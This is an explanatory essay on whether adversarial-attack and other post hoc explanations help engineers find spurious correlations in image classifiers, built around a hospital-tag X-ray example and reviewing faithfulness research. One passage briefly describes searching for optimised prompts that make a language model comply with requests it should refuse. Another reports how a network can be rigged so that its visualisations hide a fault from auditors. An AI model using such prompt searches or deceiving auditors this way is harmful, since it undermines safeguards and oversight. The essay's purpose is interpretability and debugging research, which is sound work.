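# Can explanations made with adversarial attacks help people debug real models?

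## What is an attack-derived explanation, and what would it have to do to help with debugging?

An attack-derived explanation is a claim about what a machine-learning model relies on. Someone searches for an input that changes the model's output, then infers the claim from that input. The search techniques come from security research, where people use them to fool models, but some researchers use them to explain neural networks. If a small edit to a picture changes a model's answer from "healthy" to "ill", the edit may show what the answer depended on, which may help an engineer find and fix a fault.

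Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a trained image classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and will soon be used in a hospital. She doesn't know that the classifier bases its answers on a hospital tag printed on the images. Suppose also that it is accurate on every test she has. That accuracy would not reveal the problem because, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, test images often carry the same accidental patterns as the training images. The score stays high until the model moves to a hospital with different tags or none.

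The tag is a *spurious correlation*, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no real connection to the task. A model that uses one takes a *shortcut*. Adebayo and colleagues point out that calling a feature spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. The training procedure makes no distinction between a tag and a bone spur if both help predict the label. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes another kind of fault, the overemphasised feature, which does belong to the task but carries too much weight. Its example is a classifier that labels a purse correctly only when a buckle is visible.

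Engineers usually turn to a *post hoc explanation*, which is any explanation computed for a model after training. The most familiar kind is *feature attribution*, which gives each part of an input a score meant to show its influence on the output. These scores are often drawn as a heatmap. Attack-derived explanations are also post hoc, but they work by altering the input and observing the output, whereas feature attribution scores the unaltered input.

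### Adversarial examples and robust features

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an account of why such inputs exist, and their definitions run through most of the later debate. Take a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, for instance a measure of how furry an image is. The feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label on average:

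$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \quad \rho > 0.$$

It is *robust* if some of that correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make, out of a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is *non-robust*. It helps on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can turn it against the model with a change that nobody sees. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer one sort to the other, since both reduce error. (Whether models in practice lean on non-robust features is a matter for experiment, and comes later.)

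*Adversarial training* is the standard way of discouraging non-robust features. In place of the average loss on the training data, it minimises the average of the worst loss within reach of the attacker:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_\theta$ for its loss. The permitted changes are typically all those below some small size. The result is a *robust model*; a model trained without this protection is an *ordinary model*.

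A feature can be robust without being relevant to the task. A hospital tag, for example, is a block of bright letters, and changing each pixel by a few grey levels can't add or erase one. The tag would normally count as a robust feature under the definitions above, so adversarial training wouldn't particularly push a model to ignore it. A faint texture in bone, meanwhile, could be medically real but non-robust. The definitions classify features by how they respond to small changes, but the engineer needs to know which ones are relevant to the task.

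### The search

Most of the methods in this field solve some version of one problem. Let $f$ now stand for the model and $t$ for the output that the researcher wants to produce. The search looks for an input

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; L\big(f(x'),\, t\big) \;+\; \lambda\, P(x').$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model's output is close to $t$. The penalty $P$ is large when $x'$ looks unnatural or is far from the starting input. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. When the model's gradients are available, the computer starts from some input, uses them to find a small change that would lower the total, makes that change and repeats.

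*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) was an early paper to propose this search as a way to explain models, using distance from the original input as $P$. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) still writes the problem as a loss towards the target plus a weighted penalty. A classic attack replaces the penalty with a hard limit. Ilyas and colleagues minimise the loss towards the target class among inputs within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original.

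*Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats explanations of this type and adversarial attacks as the same optimisation problem, and examines why one nevertheless seems to explain something and the other does not. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) likewise finds no precise line between them in how people implement them. Much of the practical difference lies in the penalty $P$. If $P$ penalises only the size of the change, the search on an ordinary image model tends to return what looks like noise, which changes the output but gives an engineer nothing to act on. If $P$ favours realistic pictures, the search returns something a person can describe. But that penalty comes from the researcher, not from the model under inspection, so the more strongly it shapes the search, the more of the final picture may come from the penalty rather than the model.

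More basically, if the size limit allows only invisible changes, the search cannot draw or erase a hospital tag, so it can never show the engineer one.

### Four ways to fill it in

**Amplifying a feature of a robust model.** Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, work with the last internal layer of a network, whose numbers feed directly into the final decision. They pick one of these numbers, $r_i$, and change the input $x_0$ to make it as large as possible:

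$$x^{*} = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta} \; r_i(x_0 + \delta).$$

Here the target is an internal value instead of an output class, and there is no penalty $P$. Adversarial training is supposed to make the penalty unnecessary, because it has already discouraged the model from responding to invisible patterns. Singla and colleagues use the same method and call it a "feature attack". They start with a real photograph that strongly activates the feature, increase the activation step by step up to a limit on the total change, and see what becomes more prominent in the image. If a heatmap covers a monkey's body in one photograph and its face in another, the amplified images may show which part matters. The model under inspection is often an ordinary one, though, and the robust model then serves as a *proxy model*, a second model whose features or gradients someone uses to explain the first. Singla and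 colleagues acknowledge that the features may then describe the data without being part of the inspected model's own representation.

A patch is a small image that changes a classifier's answer wherever someone pastes it. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) make patches with a *generator*, a model that produces realistic images, by altering its internal values until the resulting image has the desired effect. They average the loss over many background images, positions and distortions so that the patch does not depend on one particular photograph. They also add a penalty with up to four parts. One discourages fine-grained pixel noise. Another uses a network trained to tell real images from generated ones to make the patch look more realistic. The last two use a further classifier to favour patches that look clearly like some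 particular thing and unlike the target class. This "disguise" matters because we learn nothing from a patch that makes a classifier label a bee as a fly by looking like a fly. If the patch shows coloured circles instead, it suggests that the classifier has learned an association it should not have.

**Editing images with a generator.** Here the search starts from one image and ends in a *counterfactual image*, an edited version that the classifier labels differently. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ask that such edits be small, realistic and meaningful to a person. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, get there by running an ordinary attack through a filter:

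$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(f(F_\tau(x')),\, t\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x).$$

The filter $F_\tau$ is a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images. It adds noise to the picture up to a level $\tau$ and then cleans it, which removes the fine patterns that attacks usually exploit, so the attack has to find a change that survives the cleaning. The term $d$ keeps the result near the original $x$, and a second stage restores the original picture outside the regions that changed most. For the knee classifier, a good counterfactual of an "arthritis" image would be the same knee with the tag gone. This works only if the generator can produce an X-ray without a tag, and it learned what X-rays look like from its own training data.

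**Searching for prompts.** When the model is a language model, $x'$ is text and $t$ is a behaviour, such as giving a particular false answer or complying with a request that the model should refuse. The loss is low when the model gives the target text a high probability. Text comes in separate units, so the search can't adjust a word slightly as it can a pixel. Instead, it swaps pieces of the prompt and keeps the swaps that help. An optional penalty measures how unlike normal writing the prompt is. The result is an *optimised prompt*. Without a penalty, it can be a string that no user would type, which makes it hard to describe what the model responded to.

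### Five steps of debugging

To get from a striking picture to a repaired model, an engineer has to notice a fault, state it, confirm it on the deployed model (the one in use, or about to be), repair it, and check the repair. An attack can help with all five steps, but more with some than others.

Attack-derived explanations can help most with *noticing* a fault. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that any tool that works from a dataset can only describe how a model treats the features in that dataset. What the paper calls *feature synthesis* methods construct inputs from scratch to produce a chosen output, so they could in principle find a trigger that appears in none of the engineer's images. They also produce a great many false leads. Engstrom and colleagues stress how easily an attacker can push an ordinary network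 into almost any wrong answer, so a successful search is only weak evidence that the model has a fault worth fixing.

A person has to *state* the fault. "The model looks at the corner of the image" is too vague to be wrong. "If we add the tag to an X-ray of a healthy knee, the answer changes to arthritis in most cases" could turn out false, and it tells the engineer what to do next. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that debugging claims in general need predictable effects when someone intervenes, and "clear criteria for success or failure". Synthesised images make the fault harder to state because, as Casper, Li and colleagues note, a patch may work through the object that people see in it or through a hidden pattern in the same pixels, and only more testing can show which.

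*Confirmation* is that testing step. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues do it with a copy/paste attack. If the patch seems to show a traffic light, they paste a photograph of a real traffic light into new images and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. The photograph did not come from the search, so it is unlikely to carry the same hidden pattern. Adebayo and colleagues define a score that would do the same job for the tag. It covers untagged images that the model does not already assign to the class associated with the tag, and measures the share that move into that class once the tag is added. Either test has to run on the deployed model, because a proxy can have faults that the deployed model does not.

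The engineer may be able to make the *repair* without an attack, by cropping out the tags and retraining. If the feature is harder to remove, the search can supply training material. Delzer and Bender describe a method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, that adds counterfactual images to the training set to break the link between the spurious feature and the label. *Checking* means repeating the confirmation test, measuring accuracy on images in which tag and disease no longer go together, and searching again in case the model now relies on another shortcut. A second search that finds nothing is weak reassurance, because the search may have been poor.

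In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues divide the work differently, into a cycle of four steps: reveal a bias, build a representation of it inside the model, revise the model and evaluate it again. This approach comes from *Reveal to Revise* (2023), which repeats the steps until no further weaknesses appear. The cycle has no separate step for confirmation. Leaving that step out is easier to defend when the explanation comes from the model under repair, as it does in their work, than when it comes from a robust proxy or has passed through a generator.

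### Known and unknown faults

Every step after the first depends on the engineer having a suspicion. If a colleague mentions that one hospital sent most of the arthritic knees and stamps a tag on its images, her problem is nearly solved. She can paste the tag onto some images, cover it on others and count how often the model's answer changes. An attack-derived explanation might still help her, but it would have to improve on a test she can do in an afternoon with an image editor.

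The engineer in the original case has had no such tip. She needs a method that takes her from no suspicion to the right one, which is much harder. She has to choose which outputs the search should target, then discard most of the many candidates it returns. The right candidate has to be clear enough for her to recognise a tag in it, even though she was not looking for tags. She also has to know enough about radiology, or ask someone who does, to see that the model should not rely on a tag, and she has to avoid reporting a fault in a sound model. An explanation method can be good at confirming known faults and still be useless to her. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, observes that people have to be aware of a shortcut before they can mitigate it. The hospital-tag experiment that Adebayo and colleagues built around this case tests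 whether explanations can create that awareness.

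## When is an explanation faithful, and when does it only look convincing?

An explanation can also lead an engineer to suspect the wrong cause. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. If someone attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on human-written explanations, the generator will produce the sort of reason a person would give, but nothing in its training ties that reason to the classifier's computation.

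Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases like that of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which they say may be "the worst-case scenario", the judge acts on a reason that played no part in the prediction. An implausible explanation would at least put the judge on guard. Similarly, if an explanation clearly shows the engineer the wrong fault in her knee classifier, she crops out the tags, retrains, and approves a classifier that was relying on something other than the tags all along.

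They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model. They also rule out measuring how well people perform with the explanation. For example, a heatmap might highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to distrust the model and would do better at their task, although every highlight is false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this kind of benefit as a third quality, utility. Engineers ultimately want utility, but they would need luck to repair a model by following a false account of it.

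Plausibility doesn't seem to work as a rough substitute for faithfulness either. For three language models on one dataset of sentence pairs, *ICE* (2026) found no correlation ($|r| < 0.04$) between how closely explanations agreed with human ones and how faithful they were by its own measure.

In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object to plausibility even as a design goal. The person giving an explanation may want to persuade, but the person receiving it wants to understand the decision, especially if the decision is wrong. A system built to sound convincing will give a good reason for a bad decision, and they consider it an ethical problem to pursue plausibility.

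In their invented example, one component selects words from a film review and another classifies the review from those words alone. The review mentions Iran and says the writer was disappointed that the film was so short. The selecting component reacts to "Iran", which happens to correlate with negative reviews in its training data, but it has learned to imitate human highlights, so it passes on "disappointed". The explanation is faithful by the usual standard, because the classifying component provably received only that word, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the classification.

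They also tested real systems of this type by training a separate classifier on the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one system on film reviews, the classifier recovered the system's decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the system used the positions, but they did carry information about its decision that readers wouldn't think to look for.

### What a readability penalty does to the answer

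In explanations made with attacks, the penalty $P$ that makes the search result readable also creates a tradeoff between faithfulness and plausibility. If the model relies on the changes that $P$ discourages, the penalty hides them.

A toy classifier with two features makes this concrete. Let $v$ be the strength of a visible mark and $h$ the strength of a faint pixel pattern that nobody can see. The classifier computes

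$$s = v + 4h$$

and answers "ill" when $s$ reaches 1. The starting image has neither feature, so its answer is "healthy". The search looks for the cheapest change that makes the answer "ill", where the cost is

$$v^2 + h^2 + \lambda h^2.$$

The first two terms measure the size of the change. The last is the readability penalty, an extra charge for using the invisible pattern. Minimising the cost subject to $v + 4h = 1$ gives

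$$v = \frac{1+\lambda}{17+\lambda}, \qquad h = \frac{4}{17+\lambda}.$$

| Penalty weight λ | Visible mark v | Invisible pattern h | Share of the score from the mark | Answer with the mark alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 6% | healthy |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 50% | healthy |
| 143 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 90% | healthy |
| without limit | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | ill |

The classifier is the same in every row. With no penalty, the search relies almost entirely on the pattern, and the engineer sees nothing she can describe. At a weight of 143, she sees a strong mark and will naturally assume it changed the answer, but if she adds only the mark to the starting image, the score is 0.9 and the answer stays "healthy". The mark changes the answer by itself only once the penalty has ruled out the pattern completely. The search then can't reveal the pattern, although the classifier is four times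 as sensitive to it as to the mark.

Now suppose that in ordinary images the pattern has strength 0.3 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, while the mark appears in both groups at a strength of at most 0.1. Ill patients then score between 1.2 and 1.3, and healthy ones between 0 and 0.1. Erasing every mark would not change any of the model's answers on these images, even though the readable explanation led the engineer to the mark.

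But if the pattern had never occurred in the ordinary images and ill patients had marks of strength 1.2, the readable explanation would have been right. The search would still have returned the same results, because it uses only the classifier, the starting image and the penalty, and doesn't measure how often either feature occurs.

The penalty can't create a sensitivity that the classifier lacks, so if the classifier gave the mark no weight, this search would never add one. This is less certain with real penalties, since a generator may add details that the classifier ignores.

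### Three claims and a test for each

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide an explanation into evidence taken from the model and a person's interpretation of that evidence. In an attack, the altered input and the changed output are the evidence. What the engineer writes in her report may go much further, and it helps to separate three claims she could be making:

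- **The flip claim:** this input changes the model's output.
- **The cause claim:** the feature that a person names in the input caused the change.
- **The reliance claim:** the model relies on that feature in ordinary data.

A developer can check that the change flips the model's prediction by rerunning the deployed model on the saved image. The test can fail if the search for the change ran on a proxy model, or if saving the image rounded away a very small change. Otherwise it is easy to pass, even with unreadable noise, and it doesn't show why the prediction flipped.

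To test the cause claim, she must change only the named feature. In the toy example, she would keep the mark and set the pattern back to zero. With real images, she can paint the tag out of the altered X-ray, or paste a photograph of a real tag onto the original, as Casper and colleagues do in their copy/paste attacks. She should record the change in the score as well as whether the answer flips, or she will miss partial causes. The mark of strength 0.9, for example, supplied most of the score but didn't flip the answer.

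Her edit may also do more than she intended. A pasted photograph brings its own edges and colours, and an unusual enough image may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the tag. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) shows this problem in a small language model that had to pick the illogical statement from a pair. Swapping a few words to reverse the correct answer also reversed the model's preference. Adding random noise to its internal representation of the words instead led it to give the two answers similar probabilities. The noise was meant to remove one piece of information, but it seems to have damaged the model's ability to do the task. Covering a tag with a grey box could do the same to an image classifier.

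She has to intervene on natural images to test whether the model relies on the feature. She adds the feature to some images and removes it from others, at strengths that occur naturally, and counts how often the model's answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues define a score that covers only the half of this test where the feature is added. In the toy example, the full test would immediately show that the model does not rely on the mark.

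This test can also miss features the model relies on. If either a tag or a bone spur alone is enough for the model to answer "arthritis", removing just one from an image that contains both won't change the answer, so the model appears to rely on neither. Her images may not include a rare trigger, and averaging over all of them can hide a fault that affects only one hospital.

### When the search shows something the model does not use

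*Feature visualisation* shows how much the flip claim and the reliance claim can differ. The method usually starts from random noise and searches for the image that most strongly activates one unit inside a network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note that researchers have kept adding penalties that improve the "intuitive appeal" of these images, and ask whether the images can be trusted.

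They first rigged a standard image classifier, Inception-V1, by adding a small detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during the search. The rigged unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but when the image is synthetic it copies a different unit that responds to doughnuts. A search on the "feather" unit therefore produces a picture of a doughnut. Rigging the whole last layer this way lowered accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, which needs no detector, they made searches on all 512 units in one layer of a second network produce nearly the same picture, without changing the network's accuracy.

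Under one test that Jacovi and Goldberg collected from the literature, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Feature visualisation fails this test because it explains the original and rigged networks differently, even though they make almost the same decisions on photographs. The doughnut is a correct example of something that strongly activates the rigged unit, but it doesn't show what the unit does with photographs.

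A company could use this trick to hide a fault from an outside auditor, but most engineers aren't dealing with a rigged model. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested the original Inception-V1. At each layer, they compared the activations for a class's visualisation with those for photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

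They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how a network processes natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one visualisation method. A picture might also differ from photographs in the early layers and still show the late-layer feature an engineer cares about. But the check takes little effort, and anyone who synthesises a patch could run a version of it by comparing the patch's activations with those for photographs of the object people see in it.

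Their theoretical result applies more widely. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation on image $x$, and suppose the search works perfectly, returning the images with the highest and lowest activations together with the values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Someone who ignores both images and always guesses the midpoint will never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error. Whatever rule a person uses, it fails on some other network that has the same two extreme images. The images don't even guarantee that a person can tell whether a new photograph's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require strong extra knowledge, such as knowing that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

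This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead people about the networks engineers actually train. It also applies most directly to searches for an extreme. A counterfactual image close to a real X-ray gives evidence about how the network behaves near that X-ray, but not about how it behaves on others. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm hypotheses about it. In debugging, that means using them to notice a fault and then testing it by other means.

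### Measures of faithfulness disagree

Jacovi and Goldberg ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, for a specific model, task or region of inputs, rather than by counterexamples alone. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. Judging by degree requires a way to measure faithfulness, and the available measures often conflict.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how this can happen even when nobody has made a mistake. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its answer, and let $R$ be the part of the input that an explanation picks out. Two common measures are

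$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}),$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps only the chosen part and $x^{\setminus R}$ deletes it. An explanation scores well if its sufficiency value is low, because the chosen part supports the answer alone, or if its comprehensiveness value is high, because the answer suffers without it.

Suppose the knee classifier gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.90 on an X-ray with a tag, a bone spur and a dark border. One explanation highlights the tag, and another highlights the border. The probability falls to 0.60 with only the tag and to 0.30 with only the border, so the tag does better on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better (0.30 against 0.60). Deleting the tag only lowers the probability to 0.85, because the bone spur supports the same answer. Deleting the border lowers it to 0.65, so the border does better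 on comprehensiveness, where a larger drop is better (0.25 against 0.05).

Shanklin and colleagues include a third measure, infidelity, which measures how well the explanation's scores predict the change in output under many small changes to the input. They prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, "accurately reflects the model" leaves open which comparisons matter, and people have to justify that choice by what they need the explanation for. An engineer whose hospital is about to stop using tags needs to know how the classifier's output changes when tags are removed. If the classifier is moving to a hospital that stamps a tag on every image, she needs to know how a tag affects the output when there is no bone spur.

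Language models can write reasons for their answers that read well. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) warned in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that nothing guarantees these reasons are faithful, and that researchers had no agreed way to measure faithfulness. In the same year, Yeo and colleagues applied several tests of faithfulness to one family of models, and the results disagreed. One test compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. On a set of commonsense questions, the 9-billion-parameter chat model scored 89 on this test and the 27-billion-parameter one scored 15. On two other tests, one of which Yeo and colleagues designed, the same two models scored within two points of each other.

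More recent studies have found the same problem. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two measures of faithfulness to explanations from four language models, and the measures gave conflicting labels to about half of them. Part of the conflict comes from the cutoff on one measure, where they counted only the top quarter of scores as faithful. If half of the explanations counted as faithful on the other measure, the two would conflict on at least a quarter of the explanations even if they ranked them all identically.

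Researchers can also disagree about whether the same text is faithful. A language model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its answer. A popular test of faithfulness puts a hint in the question and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) ran this check on the same data with three classifiers, which gave overall faithfulness rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. One model ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another.

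The measures do have something in common. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one measure and checked whether they improved on others. Among four tests that corrupt the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. They also trained models on a different kind of test, which makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. This training improved scores on tests of the written reasoning in 24 of 30 cases and 23 of 25.

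*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) measured how far the answer moved in three ways, and the measures agreed well when the intervention was held fixed, with correlations of at least 0.67. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from what researchers change rather than how they score the effect, although the hint experiment shows that judging the result can matter too. An engineer who reports that her explanation is "80% faithful" therefore leaves out most of what a colleague needs to know. It would be more useful to write that adding the tag at its normal brightness changed the answer on 80% of untagged X-rays from two named hospitals.

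## Can people find an unknown spurious correlation with post hoc explanations?

Even a faithful explanation helps the engineer only if she notices that it shows a fault. To test this, researchers usually plant a fault. They train a classifier on images in which an irrelevant feature always accompanies one label, check that the classifier depends on that feature, and show people its predictions and explanations. Because they planted the fault, they know what people should find.

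### A fault that fills the background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted an obvious spurious correlation by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they gave it skies and forests with no animals in them, it still sorted them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

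Heatmaps from 15 attribution methods were compared with an ideal map that marks only the background, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient version of the ideal map, but that version uses each method's own map of the empty background, so high scores on it mean less.

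They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of heatmap. *Gradient* maps score each pixel by how much slightly altering that pixel would change the model's output. *SmoothGrad* averages those scores over noisy copies of the image, and *integrated gradients* adds them up along a path from a blank image to the original. The testers rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

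With the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers said the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model. Testers rejected models more firmly when the fault made them predict the wrong breeds, and mostly cited those predictions rather than the maps as their reason.

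Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the heatmaps. That seems a little harsh for this fault, because testers' ratings did fall from 4 to 2 with two of the three kinds of map, and nothing in the task as described pointed them towards backgrounds. But every tester saw heatmaps, so we can't tell how they would have rated the same models from photographs and predictions alone. It was also an easy case, because a map that covers the bamboo instead of the dog looks obviously wrong.

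### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted smaller faults. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays with arthritis grades from 0 to 4, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they added a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the knee X-rays, for example, the signal always appeared with grade 2.

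To check that a model $f$ had learned the signal $c$ for class $j$, they calculated the *spurious score*:

$$\text{score}(c,j) = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $x$ is an image without the signal. Suppose a classifier gives 200 untagged knees a grade other than 2. If adding the tag moves 180 of them to grade 2, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85. They counted it as sound only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

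A classifier that moved 60 of the 200 knees would score 0.30 and belong to neither group. The experiment therefore covers shortcuts that decide nearly every case, which are presumably the easiest to detect. A real classifier may give some weight to both a tag and a bone spur, and we can't tell from these results how well explanations work on it.

They tested three types of explanation:

- **Feature attribution:** the three methods from the 2020 study, plus *guided backpropagation*, which traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way.
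- **Concept activation (TCAV):** a user supplies example images of a concept, such as a wrist bone or a tag, and the method measures how sensitive a class is to it.
- **Training-image ranking (influence functions):** the method ranks training images by how much each one affects the model's loss on a given test image.

None of these is an attack, so the results apply to attack-derived explanations only by analogy.

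### What the heatmaps contained

Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures of how reliable explanations are. The *known spurious signal detection measure* compares a faulty model's explanation of an image containing the spurious signal with an ideal explanation that marks only the signal. The *cause-for-concern measure* compares explanations from a faulty and a sound model on clean images. If they look alike, someone who sees only clean images can't tell from the explanations that the model is faulty. The *false alarm measure* compares explanations from the two models on images that contain the signal, and a variant compares the sound model's explanation with the ideal one. High values on either version mean that an explanation may make a sound model look faulty.

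They again used the structural similarity index for heatmaps. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag, with ranges covering gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation in brackets.

| Images | Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against the ideal tag-only map | Sound model's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | Faulty against sound model, clean image |
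|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) |
| Knees | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.41–0.48 (0.63) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) | 0.73–0.77 (0.81) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) |

The faulty models' heatmaps do mark the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers that heatmaps can confirm a visible signal they already suspect. The sound models' results suggest this advice is too optimistic. On the knees, a sound model's heatmap resembled the tag-only map nearly as much as a faulty model's did. With plain gradients on the dogs, the sound model's maps resembled it more than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71). Heatmaps seem to highlight a bright block of letters whether or not the model uses it. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted on a knee X-ray still needs to paste tags onto clean X-rays and count how many of the model's answers change.

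Guided backpropagation marks the tag most clearly, but its maps for faulty and sound models are also the most alike. The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests why. They reset a trained network's layers to random values one after another, starting from the top, and the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. A method that barely responds to what the upper layers have learned is poorly suited to distinguishing a faulty model from a sound one, even if its maps are sharp.

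On clean images, maps from faulty and sound models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods don't reveal a tag the user doesn't know about. By their own rule of thumb, though, those maps were only weakly to moderately similar. To tell whether the fault caused the difference, we need to know how similar the maps of two *sound* models are. If their similarity is also about 0.35, the difference is ordinary variation between training runs, but if it is 0.8, the fault changed the maps. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, so they could have made this comparison, but they calibrate the index with random noise (similarity below 0.00023) and natural images (below 0.005).

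A signal can be "unknown" in two ways. It may be missing from the images that the engineer inspects, as the clean-image comparison simulates. Or it may be visible in them, but she doesn't suspect it. The second is closer to her situation if her test X-rays come from the same hospitals as the training set. Her heatmaps then highlight the tag along with other things, and she has to realise that the tag matters.

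All four methods failed to reveal the background blur, even on images that contained it. The similarity between their maps and the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. A heatmap shows where a model is sensitive, and background blur is hard to show as a location.

Explanations can also fail to reveal a spurious correlation in text. *Attention* scores are the weights a text model uses to combine information from different words, and people sometimes read them as explanations. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports an experiment that gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

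*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reuses the planted-fault design to choose between attribution methods. Its faithfulness tests favoured the same method as its comparison on the planted fault. This result may help an engineer pick a better heatmap, but only someone who already knows the fault can make the comparison.

The other types of explanation depend even more on what the user thinks to check. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur. It could not distinguish faulty models from sound ones when given only the anatomy a radiologist would check, such as the finger joints and wrist. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples.

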